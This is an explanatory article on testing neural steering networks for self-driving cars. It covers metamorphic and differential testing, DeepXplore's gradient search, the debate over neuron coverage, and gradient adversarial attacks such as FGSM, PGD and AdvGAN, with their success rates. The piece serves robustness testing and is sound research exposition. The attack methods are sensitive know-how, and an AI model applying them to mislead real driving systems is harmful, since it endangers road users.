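# Finding steering failures by gradients or by scene parameters, and what metamorphic failure rates measure

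## Steering networks, test oracles and the two kinds of search

A steering network is a neural network that turns an image from a car's front camera into a steering angle. Engineers call this end-to-end driving because one learned function replaces a chain of programs that find the lane markings, plan a path and turn the wheel. Here f is the network, x is the image and f(x) is the angle. Testing the network means looking for images on which f(x) is wrong. For most images nobody has written down the right angle, so a tester needs some other rule for calling an output wrong. There are also far more possible images than anyone could try, so the tester needs a way of searching.

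### DAVE-2 and the Udacity drives

In 1989, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN showed that a small network could steer a car on public roads. Later testing work builds on DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues developed at the chip maker Nvidia and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They collected about 72 hours of ordinary human driving, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, fog, rain and snow. Three cameras behind the windshield filmed the road while a computer logged the driver's steering. The network was trained to predict 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because on a straight road r is infinite but 1/r is zero.

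The network has nine layers. The first normalises the image, the next five slide small filters across it, and the last three combine the results into a single number. The network contains about 250,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts to reduce the mean squared difference between the network's command and the human's.

A driver who stays in the lane never demonstrates how to get back into it. So the Nvidia team added training images that looked as if the car had drifted or turned, taken from the side cameras or made by warping a recorded frame. They changed the target for these images to the command that would bring the car back within two seconds. The correct steering angle therefore changes with the image, which matters when choosing a test.

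Bojarski and colleagues then evaluated the network in closed loop, meaning that its own steering determined the next image. Their simulator warped each frame of a recorded video to show the view from where the network's last command would have put the car. Each time the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, they counted one human intervention and assumed it would last six seconds, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90% autonomy. On a typical road drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time.

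Nvidia used its own recordings, but most outside researchers have worked with data from Udacity, an online education company that released recorded drives and ran a public contest to predict the driver's steering angle. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) reports that the set holds 101,397 training frames and 5,615 test frames at 640 by 480 pixels. The training frames come from five drives totalling only about 28 minutes, with direct sun, heavy shadows, some very tight turns and a fair amount of traffic. The steering labels run to 25 degrees either way, which contestants' networks rescaled to between −1 and 1. Udacity's *Challenges 2 & 3*, a note attached to one release, warns that the left and centre cameras were accidentally swapped.

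Udacity scored entries by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and human angle. This score can make a network look better than it is. Du and colleagues trained the DAVE-2 architecture on the Udacity frames and got an RMSE of 0.09 with light alteration of the training images and 0.19 with heavy alteration. They judged the second result little better than predicting an angle of zero every time. Some testing papers instead report one minus the square of this error. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports "accuracies" of 99.91% to 99.96% for its three DAVE-2 variants this way. If the two groups used the same units, a network that always steered straight ahead would score about 96%. A network can therefore have a low average error on recorded frames and still predict bad angles on some of them.

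"Udacity" can also refer to the company's driving simulator, whose source code it released in February 2017. Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017) reported that users steer a car around a track to collect images and angles. A network can drive the car in the simulator, whereas on the recorded frames it only predicts one angle at a time, and a bad prediction has no effect on the next frame.

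### When nobody knows the right angle

A test oracle is a rule that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats this problem as a bottleneck for test automation in general, because programs can generate millions of inputs but somebody has to check the outputs. For a recorded frame, the human driver's steering angle serves as a rough oracle. If a tester darkens the frame or adds rain to it, there is no recorded human steering angle for the altered image.

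Even the human driver's steering angle is only one of several acceptable answers. Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) note in *DeepTest* that there is "usually no single correct steering angle for a given image", since a car can tolerate small variations. Newer systems that predict a path instead of an angle have the same problem. Waymo, the robotaxi company, runs an end-to-end driving challenge in which human raters score three possible trajectories per scene from 0 to 10, and a submission earns credit based on the rated trajectory closest to its own. This works for a fixed set of scenes, but rating thousands of machine-made variants this way would be expensive.

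Testers fall back on partial oracles, which can judge some outputs even when the right answer is unknown. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) calls differential and metamorphic testing the most influential of these.

Differential testing gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and treats disagreement as the sign of an error. If one steering network turns left and two others turn right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, developed the method on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. He warned that two programs may differ and both be correct, because the language standard leaves some choices open. The problem is worse for steering, which has no written standard. Two networks will also hardly ever output exactly the same number, so a tester has to choose how large a gap counts as disagreement.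 The method also misses any error that all the systems share, and networks trained on the same 28 minutes of road may well share some.

Metamorphic testing needs only one system. It checks a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the output may change when the input changes in a known way. The standard example for steering is that dimming the image should leave the angle nearly the same. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the idea in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), using ordinary algorithms. Suppose a program reports the shortest distance between two points in a large network of two-way roads. Checking that answer directly is impractical. But the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a, so the tester swaps the endpoints and runs the program again. If the two distances differ, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the true distance.

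There is a real gap between that example and the steering one. The symmetry of distances is a theorem. The claim that a dimmed road calls for the same angle is a judgement, and it holds only roughly, so the tester must add a tolerance ε, the largest change of angle that the test still accepts:

|f(dimmed x) − f(x)| ≤ ε

A larger ε produces fewer false alarms over harmless changes in steering but misses more real errors. The metamorphic relation also has to suit the change made to the image. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) shifted images sideways before feeding them to PilotNet, the later name of DAVE-2. The steering output changed roughly in proportion to the shift, as it should when a car has moved in its lane. A test that required an unchanged angle after a large shift would report this correct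 behaviour as a failure.

A network can also pass such a test when its steering angles are wrong. A network that outputs zero for every image satisfies the dimming relation, even with ε set to zero, but it cannot steer around a bend. The relation measures consistency between two outputs, so the result is evidence about correctness only when there is reason to think that f(x) was acceptable.

### The search problem

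Let x be a seed image, the unmodified picture from which a test begins. Let t describe a change and S the set of changes that the tester allows, and write T_t(x) for the image after the change. The search problem is then:

find the t in S that makes |f(T_t(x)) − f(x)| as large as possible.

If the largest value exceeds ε, the network has violated the relation on this seed. For brightness, t is one number added to every pixel value, and S is an interval such as −50 to +50 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When each pixel value can change separately, t holds a number for each one, and S limits their overall size. When a program called a renderer draws the image from a scene description, t changes that description (the hour of the day, the position of a parked van) and the renderer draws a new image. Differential testing has the same form, with a second network's angle on the changed image replacing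 f(x).

Maximising over S determines whether any allowed change breaks the relation. A tester can instead draw t at random from a probability distribution on S and record how often the relation breaks. This frequency is the failure rate A. The worst-case failure rate W is the share of seeds with at least one violating change. The two rates can differ greatly. If, for each seed, exactly two of the 101 whole-number brightness settings from −50 to +50 move the angle by more than ε, then A is about 2% when settings are drawn uniformly, and W is 100%.

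A can never exceed W. Widening S can only raise W or leave it unchanged, but it can move A in either direction. For example, if the tester extends the brightness range to ±100 and finds no new failures, A drops to about 1% with no change in the network. A also depends on the distribution, so a rate reported without one has no clear meaning. Computing W requires the true maximum, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some, so testers usually report a lower bound.

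### Gradients, pixel distance and access

The choice of search method depends on what the tester can get out of the network. The gradient of f at an image x lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the steering angle would change if that value rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) explain in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that training also uses gradients. An optimiser computes how the error varies with the weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Pei and colleagues point out that a tester can run much the same calculation while keeping the weights fixed and changing the image.

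Du and colleagues fed their copy of DAVE-2 images of 120 by 320 pixels in three colours, so each image contained 115,200 numbers. Changing each number separately to learn its effect would take 115,200 runs of the network, whereas one backward pass through the layers gives every entry of the gradient at once. But a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x, so a search that follows it uphill can stop at a local maximum when there is a higher one elsewhere in S.

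Gradients made adversarial examples famous. These are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network's output wrong. If the network names objects, the output is wrong when the name changes, but for a steering network the attacker must again decide how many degrees of error count.

"Slightly" also needs a measure, and the two common ones are distances between lists of pixel values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 1 to each of the 115,200 values gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1 and an ℓ2 distance of about 339. Changing one value from 0 to 255 gives 255 on both, so this single speck is the smaller change by ℓ2 but 255 times larger by ℓ∞. Neither distance reflects very well how much the meaning of a picture changes. Dimming the whole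 picture by 40 gives an ℓ2 distance of more than 13,000, but a driver would see the same road in slightly worse light.

A tester with white-box access has the network's weights and can therefore compute gradients. With black-box access, the tester can only submit images and read the steering angles. A black-box search tries inputs, for example at random or by favouring changes close to ones that caused errors before.

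### Four combinations

Two separate choices have now come up: what the tester varies, and what guides the search. Crossing them gives four kinds of method.

| What varies | Guided by gradients | Guided by trying inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of an existing image | DeepXplore | DeepTest |
| Parameters of a rendered scene | Gradient search through a differentiable renderer | VerifAI, with scenes written in Scenic |

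DeepXplore uses gradients to find images on which several networks disagree. DeepTest applies ready-made operations such as blur, rotation and fog to recorded frames and keeps the combinations that activate new neurons. It reads the network's internal activity but never computes a gradient, so the columns group methods by how they guide the search rather than by their access to the network. Scenic is a language for describing driving scenes, and VerifAI is a toolkit that samples such scenes to search for failures. Methods in the remaining cell need a differentiable renderer, which produces both an image and its derivative with respect to the scene parameters. Ordinary simulators do not supply that derivative.

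The common contrast between "gradient-guided" and "semantic" testing combines two separate choices, how the search is guided and what it can change. Semantic here means that the changes have a plain interpretation, such as rain or a lower sun. If DeepXplore finds failures on more seeds than a sampler of Scenic scenes does, the reason may be its use of gradients or its ability to change pixels. A search that can alter a picture in thousands of independent ways has more chances to cause a failure than one that can only move the sun and a few cars. An experiment has to hold the search space S fixed and change only the guidance to isolate the effect of gradients, and do the reverse to isolate the effect of scene parameters.

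The word "semantic" does not match the rows of the table neatly. DeepTest's fog has a plain meaning, but it is a filter laid over a finished photograph and does not account for how far away anything in the picture is. DeepXplore has a setting that limits the gradient to brightening or darkening the whole image, so its gradient-guided pixel search adjusts only brightness, which also has a plain meaning.

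## How DeepXplore changes an image until steering networks disagree

DeepXplore needs at least two trained networks that do the same job. It starts from an image on which they agree and changes it step by step to make their outputs differ more. Pei and colleagues gave the search a second aim, to activate neurons that no earlier test had activated, because they expected a search for disagreement alone to keep finding the same underlying fault in slightly different images. Most of the later argument about the method concerns this second aim.

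### The algorithm line by line

The published algorithm is written for classifiers, networks that output a probability for each of several labels. Let F_k(x)[c] be the probability that network k gives label c on image x.

The program takes a seed image from a pool of unlabelled images, returning to the start of the pool when it runs out. All the networks should give the seed the same label, and that label becomes c. The program then picks one network, j, at random. It tries to make network j abandon the label while the others keep it, by changing x so as to raise

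Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ1·F_j(x)[c] + λ2·f_n(x)

The sum is the other networks' confidence in c. Network j's confidence has a minus sign, so the total rises as that confidence falls, and λ1 sets how much this counts. In the last term, f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no saved test has yet activated, and λ2 is the weight on waking it up. The program picks a fresh inactive neuron at every step. (The formula has one such neuron, while the pseudocode adds one from each network.)

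At each step the program computes the gradient G of this total with respect to the pixels, keeping the networks' weights fixed. It passes G through a constraint, which deletes or reshapes any change the tester does not allow, and then moves the image:

x ← x + s·G

Here s is the step size. The program runs all the networks on the new image. If network j gives a different label from the others, the program saves the image as a test, records which neurons it activated and goes on to the next seed. Otherwise, it takes another step from the current image. The run ends when the saved tests reach the neuron coverage that the tester chose beforehand.

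The stopping rule depends on coverage, not on the number of errors found. As printed, the inner loop also runs forever if changing a seed never makes the networks disagree. A working program needs a cap on the number of steps, and in one experiment Pei and colleagues stopped after 1,000. A different cap would give a different number of "seeds with a difference". Because the algorithm chooses networks and neurons at random, two runs on the same seeds can also produce different tests unless the tester fixes the random number generator.

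### From labels to angles

A steering network outputs an angle instead of a label, and two networks rarely output exactly the same angle. Taken literally, the algorithm would therefore reject almost every seed and accept almost every changed image.

The objective is easy to adapt to steering by replacing the probability F_k(x)[c] with the angle f_k(x). The search then pushes network j's angle one way and the other networks' angles the opposite way. The stopping rule also needs a definition of "different". Pei and colleagues describe the driving errors as turns in the wrong direction, and arrows on their example images show the direction of the car's turn. Two angles could count as different if they point in opposite directions or if they are more than a set number of degrees apart.

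Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) faced the same problem in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, where they tested two of the DeepXplore steering networks. They divided the range of angles into 25 bins of 2° and treated each bin as a label, which makes a classifier's scoring rule usable. But whether a change counts as an error then depends on where the bin edges fall. If the bins start at −25°, a change from 0.9° to 1.1° crosses an edge and counts as an error, while a larger change from 1.1° to 2.9° does not.

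The choice of rule affects how many disagreements are counted. A rule based on direction misses cases where both networks turn right, but one turns gently and the other turns hard enough to leave the road. On a nearly straight road, it can also count a difference of half a degree as a disagreement.

### Two steps on a toy pair

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness a on the left and b on the right, and two steering networks compute these angles, where positive means right:

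f_1 = 0.20a − 0.10b − 7

f_2 = 0.05a − 0.15b + 11.5

On a seed with a = b = 100, the angles are 3° and 1.5°, so both networks steer gently right. Suppose that opposite directions count as disagreement, the program randomly picks network 2, and λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 0. The objective is then f_1 − f_2, and its gradient is 0.15 for a and 0.05 for b. Suppose also that the tester allows only lighting changes, so both pixels must shift by the same amount. The average of the two gradient entries is positive, so the program brightens the image, here by 10 at a time.

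| | Pixels (a, b) | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 100, 100 | 3° | 1.5° |
| After step 1 | 110, 110 | 4° | 0.5° |
| After step 2 | 120, 120 | 5° | −0.5° |

After the second step one network steers right and the other left, and the program saves the image.

Without the lighting constraint, a step of size 100 along the raw gradient adds 15 to a and 5 to b. Network 1 moves to 5.5°, but network 2 stays at 1.5° because the two changes cancel in its formula. The same happens for ten steps, until the left pixel is close to its maximum. The objective rises and the gap between their angles widens with each step, but the networks never steer in opposite directions. Raising λ1 to 2 puts more weight on moving network 2. The gradient becomes 0.10 for a and 0.20 for b, and a single step leads to (110, 120), where the angles are 3° and −1°.

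If the program had randomly picked network 1, the lighting search would have darkened the image instead, taking four steps to reach (60, 60), with angles of −1° and 5.5°. The same seed can therefore produce a bright test or a dark one, depending on which network the program picks. Real networks are not linear, so their gradients change as the image changes, and the program has to recompute them at every step.

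### Lighting, rectangles and dirt

Pei and colleagues wrote three constraints for images. The lighting constraint replaces the gradient with a single number, as in the toy example. Every pixel value rises by the same amount if the mean of G is positive, and falls by that amount otherwise.

Another constraint imitates something covering part of the camera. It applies the gradient only inside one small rectangle, which the program may place anywhere in the image. The pixels inside can change independently, so the rectangle can take on whatever pattern the gradient produces and need not look like a plain sticker.

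To simulate dirt on the lens, DeepXplore picks a tiny square patch at each step. If the average gradient in the patch is positive, it sets the gradient there to zero, so the patch can darken but not brighten. Over many steps, small dark spots build up across the picture.

The paper's example figure shows all three. In every other experiment on images, the team used lighting alone, and this includes the driving counts. Those counts come from a much smaller search than the phrase "gradient-guided white-box testing" suggests. If each step adds or subtracts the same amount from every pixel, then after any number of steps the image is

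x = x_0 + b·1

where x_0 is the seed, 1 is an image with every value equal to one, and b is one number. The search moves along a line through a space of many thousands of dimensions. The derivative of the objective with respect to b is the sum of all the entries of G, which always has the same sign as their mean. So the gradient's only job here is to decide whether to brighten or darken.

At the step size of 10 that the team used for driving, b can only be a multiple of 10, which leaves 51 possible values between −250 and 250. A tester without access to the networks' weights could try all 51 on every seed. This would also find disagreements that the gradient search misses, because that search can get stuck at a local peak, stepping back and forth as the sign of the mean flips. In a later version of the paper, Pei and colleagues wrote that for some simple transformations a tester can check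 every case and so show that none causes an error, but that their own local search gives no such guarantee.

The driving results are therefore weak evidence for the value of gradients themselves. Gradients would matter much more under the rectangle constraint, where hundreds of pixels can vary separately, but the paper reports no driving counts for it. Gradients also do not cover some conditions a driver would worry about. The later version of the paper describes snow and rain as effects for which a tester cannot easily compute a gradient, and lists shadows from other objects as an open problem.

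### What the driving counts measure

DeepXplore tested three steering networks based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 and trained on the Udacity data. DAVE-orig follows the original design. DAVE-norminit removes a normalisation layer and rescales the random initial weights. DAVE-dropout has fewer layers and adds dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not rely too much on any of them.

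From 2,000 seeds per run, DeepXplore found 1,720 differences for DAVE-orig (86% of seeds), 1,866 for DAVE-norminit (93%) and 1,930 for DAVE-dropout (97%). It found the first difference in about half a second on a laptop with a graphics card. In the best-known example, DAVE-2 steers left on a bend beside a guardrail, but steers right, towards the rail, on a slightly darker copy of the frame. Pei and colleagues describe this as a crash, although no car moved and the result is a prediction on a single recorded image.

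For each seed, the program searched for any brightness at which the networks disagreed. The figures of 86% to 97% therefore resemble a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate W, where failure means that the networks disagree. They don't measure how often the networks fail overall, and they give almost no information about the failure rate A under randomly drawn changes of light.

The lighting constraint fixes the form of the change but not its size, so only the valid range of pixel values limits how dark or bright an image can become. A frame with 200 subtracted from every pixel is mostly black, and a disagreement between the networks on it may reveal little about driving at dusk.

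Pei and colleagues varied the step size from 0.01 to 100, and the average time to the first difference between the steering networks stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 seconds. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the same change moved the time between about 1 and 9 seconds. The steady driving result is odd because, if a step of 0.01 adds 0.01 to each pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, a hundred steps shift the picture by only one grey level. Either the networks were already close to disagreeing on the seed images where differences appeared first, or some fixed overhead takes up most of the half second. If the networks were that close, finding a difference is better evidence of that closeness than of the search's power.

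The counts also depend on which networks the tester compares. Pei and colleagues showed this with LeNet-1, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained slightly different copies and counted the steps needed to make each copy disagree with the original.

| Difference between the two copies | Average steps to the first disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1 training image | none found within 1,000 |
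| 100 training images | 616 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |
| 1 extra filter per layer | 70 |
| 4 extra filters per layer | 19 |

A tester can lower the number of differences found by comparing near-identical networks, or raise it by picking networks that differ a lot, without changing how well any of them drives. Among the three steering networks, DAVE-dropout had the smallest average error on recorded frames but the most differences, while DAVE-orig had the largest error and the fewest differences. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to rule out using the count as a score.

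### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Classic adversarial attacks keep their changes tiny so that the original label still applies. DeepXplore looks for disagreement between networks, so it can make large, visible changes without anyone relabelling the image, but it misses errors that all the networks share.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limit but did not find it a significant problem in practice, since developers usually build and train their networks independently and all of them are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each of three networks is wrong on 5% of images and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on about 0.01%. If their errors coincide completely, all three are wrong together on 5%, and differential testing finds none of those errors.

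The three steering networks are much closer to the second case than the argument assumes. They all derive from one design and were trained on recordings from the same company. If those recordings include no unlit roads at night, all three networks may respond to darkness in the same poor way, for instance by steering straight ahead. A search over brightness would then miss their worst failures because the networks would still agree. A fairer test would use networks with different designs, trained on different roads, but that is more expensive.

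When the networks disagree, the tester still has to find out which one is wrong. Suppose the correct angle on the brighter image in the toy example is 2°. Network 1 is then off by 3° and network 2 by only 2.5°, even though network 2 steers left while the road bends right. Both networks may also be right, as when a car can pass an obstacle on either side.

With three or more networks, the tester can label new images by majority vote, as Pei and colleagues did for digit recognition. They added 100 DeepXplore images to the training set and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. Voting suits digits because each image has exactly one right answer out of ten. Steering angles have no natural majority when the networks output 4°, 1° and −3°, and two networks with the same bias will outvote a correct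 third.

Disagreement is more informative when the tester trusts one of the networks. In another digit experiment, the team trained one network on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "one". DeepXplore generated images that the clean network classified as nine and the other as one. The team then looked up the training images most similar to these and identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. An engineer who checks a new steering network against an older version with a long record on the road is in a similar position, although the two versions can share errors.

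### Neuron coverage and the case for it

The other term in the objective is based on an analogy with code coverage in ordinary software, which is the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Programmers measure it because a test cannot expose a bug in a line it never runs. Code coverage is useless for neural networks because almost any image runs every line. Pei and colleagues fed ten random images to each of their networks, and every network reached 100% code coverage.

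DeepXplore proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are covered. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all tests" where it should have "for at least one test". As printed, adding a test could never raise coverage.) With t at 0.75, the ten images covered between 2.5% and 3.9% of the neurons in the steering networks.

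DeepXplore illustrates the idea with a network that tells faces from cars, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the combination makes the network mistake a clown for a car, ordinary test photographs will probably never reveal the mistake, because few of them contain a red nose. A search that activates idle neurons might find it. However, separate pictures of a pale nose and a red car would satisfy the coverage metric for both neurons without testing them together.

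Pei and colleagues supported the metric with an experiment on LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit activated about 84 neurons each and shared 74 of them on average, while two images of different digits shared only 46. Coverage therefore responds to what is in the picture, but this does not show that it helps to find errors. Neither does the comparison in which DeepXplore's tests covered about 34 percentage points more neurons than random images, because DeepXplore was searching for coverage.

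The paper's most direct test of what the coverage term contributes is an ablation. The team ran DeepXplore on 2,000 handwritten digits three times with the term (λ2 = 1) and three times without it (λ2 = 0).

| Run | Differences without the term | Differences with it | "Diversity" without | "Diversity" with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
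| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

When DeepXplore also searched for coverage, it found 10% to 14% fewer differences, but its tests were 7% to 30% more "diverse". Coverage rose by only a little over one percentage point each time. Pei and colleagues defend the trade, arguing that near-copies of one failure can easily inflate a raw count.

That is a reasonable point, but the team's measure of diversity does not support it well. They used the average ℓ1 distance between a generated image and its seed, where the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in every pixel. This measures how far the tests moved from their seeds, not how much they differ from one another. The team also used the lighting constraint here, which makes the distance equal to the size of the brightness shift multiplied by the number of pixels, apart from pixels that reach the minimum or maximum value. The coverage term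 therefore produced larger changes in brightness, but the experiment does not establish that it exposed more kinds of fault.

### The evidence against coverage

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short 2019 paper, offered an explanation for the early successes. Coverage criteria divide a space into small cells, and adversarial examples turn up throughout that space, while natural images are very sparse in it. A search that visits new cells and also pushes towards errors will keep finding errors, probably because of the push. The DeepXplore ablation fits this explanation, since the search found more differences when it no longer tried to increase coverage.

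Harel-Canada and colleagues then ran a much broader test. They took two standard attacks that use gradients to make a network's output wrong, and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across a layer, so that idle neurons fire. They varied the weight on this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, including DAVE-orig and DAVE-norminit. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage also contained more images that fooled the network.

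Testing eight networks with two attacks and four values of the threshold t gave 64 correlations. Only two were strong and positive, both for the same small digit network. Thirty-three were negative, and eight had no value. For DAVE-orig, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average when the weight on the extra term was zero, and this fell steadily to 35% as the weight grew. Higher coverage also tended to go with lower automatic scores for image realism.

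The fall from 65% to 35% counts mainly against maximising neuron coverage (NC) during a search, and less against using it to describe a finished test suite. Adding a second goal to an attack usually makes it do worse at the first, even if the second goal is a good one. Harel-Canada and colleagues "do not claim that NC is useless", but they warn against using it as an objective.

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the steering experiment also often failed to produce the higher coverage it was meant to study. On DAVE-orig, the extra term lowered coverage by 16% on average at that threshold, though it raised coverage by about 10% of its original value at t = 0.

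Their figures also show how loosely neuron coverage is defined. Before any attack, the same kind of 100-image suite covered 78% of DAVE-orig's neurons at a threshold of t = 0, 13% at 0.2 and under 1% at 0.75. Pei and colleagues counted 1,560 neurons in this network and Harel-Canada and colleagues counted 82,669, probably because one team counted each image filter once and the other counted it again at every position where it is applied. A coverage percentage therefore means very little without both the threshold and the way of counting.

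Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different methods, as in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues generated tests with the coverage-guided tool DeepHunter and retrained networks on them. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose in that study without a matching rise in network quality, and DeepHunter was less effective than an ordinary gradient attack. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues replaced coverage, which measures diversity, with a directed measure based on how large an error each test causes.

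Supporters of coverage have mostly responded by refining the measure. One family of criteria divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into sections and requires tests to reach every section. Another uses pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) counts only the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, and reports that this helps to judge how much the inputs in a test set differ in meaning.

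The most direct defence is *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). It compares structural coverage, which is based on neurons, with non-structural measures, such as how surprising an image is relative to the training data. It reports that the two complement each other and that each is useful in some practical situations. This claim is more modest than the original one and does not justify the coverage term in DeepXplore's objective.

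The metrics are still in use. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, built a tool that reports six of them and applied it to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for autonomy. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still argues from the analogy with lines of code. The newer criteria have also drawn criticism. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, re-examined one that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of neuron outputs.

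## Gradient attacks on a single steering network

DeepXplore judges each network against the others. A tester with only one network can use its own angle on the seed as the reference and look for a small change to the pixels that moves this angle a long way. With δ as the change, the search maximises |f(x + δ) − f(x)| within a pixel budget B and succeeds if the result exceeds the tolerance ε. (Papers on attacks usually write ε for the pixel budget. Here it always refers to the angle.)

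The small budget B makes the second network unnecessary, because the correct steering angle should stay the same when a person can hardly see the change. This argument gets weaker as B grows.

The difference in steering angle is zero on the seed itself, and so is the gradient of its square, so a gradient search cannot start there. Testers either start from a randomly altered copy of the seed or choose a direction in advance, trying to raise the angle in one run and lower it in another.

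### The best single step

Close to the seed, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear one:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ·g, where g = ∇f(x)

The product δ·g is the sum δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … over all pixel values, and the best step makes this sum as large as possible.

An ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel value move by up to B, whatever the others do. The tester can therefore maximise each term separately, by adding B where the gradient is positive and subtracting B where it is negative:

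δ = B·sign(g), with a predicted change of B·(|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

Under an ℓ2 budget the pixel values share one allowance. The product δ·g equals the length of δ times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between them, so the best δ points the same way as g:

δ = B·g/‖g‖₂, with a predicted change of B·‖g‖₂

Network 1 in the earlier toy pair computes 0.20a − 0.10b − 7, so its gradient is (0.20, −0.10). With B = 10, the sign step brightens the left pixel by 10 and darkens the right one by 10, which moves the angle by 3°. Brightening both pixels by 10 moved the angle by 1°. The ℓ2 step is about (8.9, −4.5) and moves the angle by 2.2°.

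Real images have far more pixels, which makes the sign step much more powerful. Suppose each of 115,200 pixel values affects the steering angle by 0.0001° per grey level. Moving all of them by two levels, each in the right direction, turns the steering by 23°. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the angle typically moves by less than 0.1°. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) attributes the success of the sign step to many small aligned changes adding up in a nearly linear network. Researchers call the step the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

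### Projected gradient descent

The linear approximation gets worse as the image moves away from the seed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + d·α·sign(∇f(x_t)))

Here x_t is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and d is +1 to raise the angle or −1 to lower it. The projection Π clips each pixel value to within B of its seed value and to the range 0 to 255. For an ℓ2 budget, the scaled gradient replaces the gradient's sign, and Π shrinks the total change to length B if it is longer.

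The tester compares |f(x_t) − f(x)| with the tolerance ε after every step. Stopping at the first violation saves time, but running all the steps and recording the largest deviation lets the tester compute the success rate for any tolerance without repeating the attack.

PGD can still end at a local maximum, so the share of seeds on which it succeeds is only a lower bound on W for that pixel budget.

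### Five attacks on contest-era networks

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) describes an early attack on two steering networks. Its authors knew of no earlier attack on an image network that outputs a number. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*. They trained three networks on Udacity frames: the contest entry Epoch, a version of DAVE-2, and an adaptation of the image classifier VGG16. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the output by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is 7.5° if 1 stands for 25°, as in the contest data that Du and colleagues describe.

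The iterated sign attack takes five steps. "Opt" searches, in up to 100 steps, for a small change that brings the output to a chosen wrong angle. AdvGAN trains a second network to produce the altered images. The two "universal" versions apply the same pattern to every frame.

| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated sign attack | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Opt | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
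| Opt, universal | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| AdvGAN | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| AdvGAN, universal | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the sign attack's weak results in the first row to the crudeness of adding signs, but the attacks could also change pixels by very different amounts. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the sign attack had a control parameter of 0.01. Even if that was the size of each of its five steps, it could change a pixel value by at most 0.05. AdvGAN could change each value by up to 0.3, or about 76 grey levels. The team noticed that AdvGAN's patterns resembled yellow and white lane lines. If an attack can add something like a lane line to the road, it is no longer obvious that the correct steering angle stays the same.

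Attacks built on one network rarely worked on another. Their success rate fell to an average of 4%, with a maximum of 30%. This suits differential testing, because a pattern that misleads one network will usually leave the others near their original steering angles.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *AD²* (2026) calls the networks simple and the success rule restrictive, since a deviation in steering angle may not lead to a traffic violation.

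### Newer driving models

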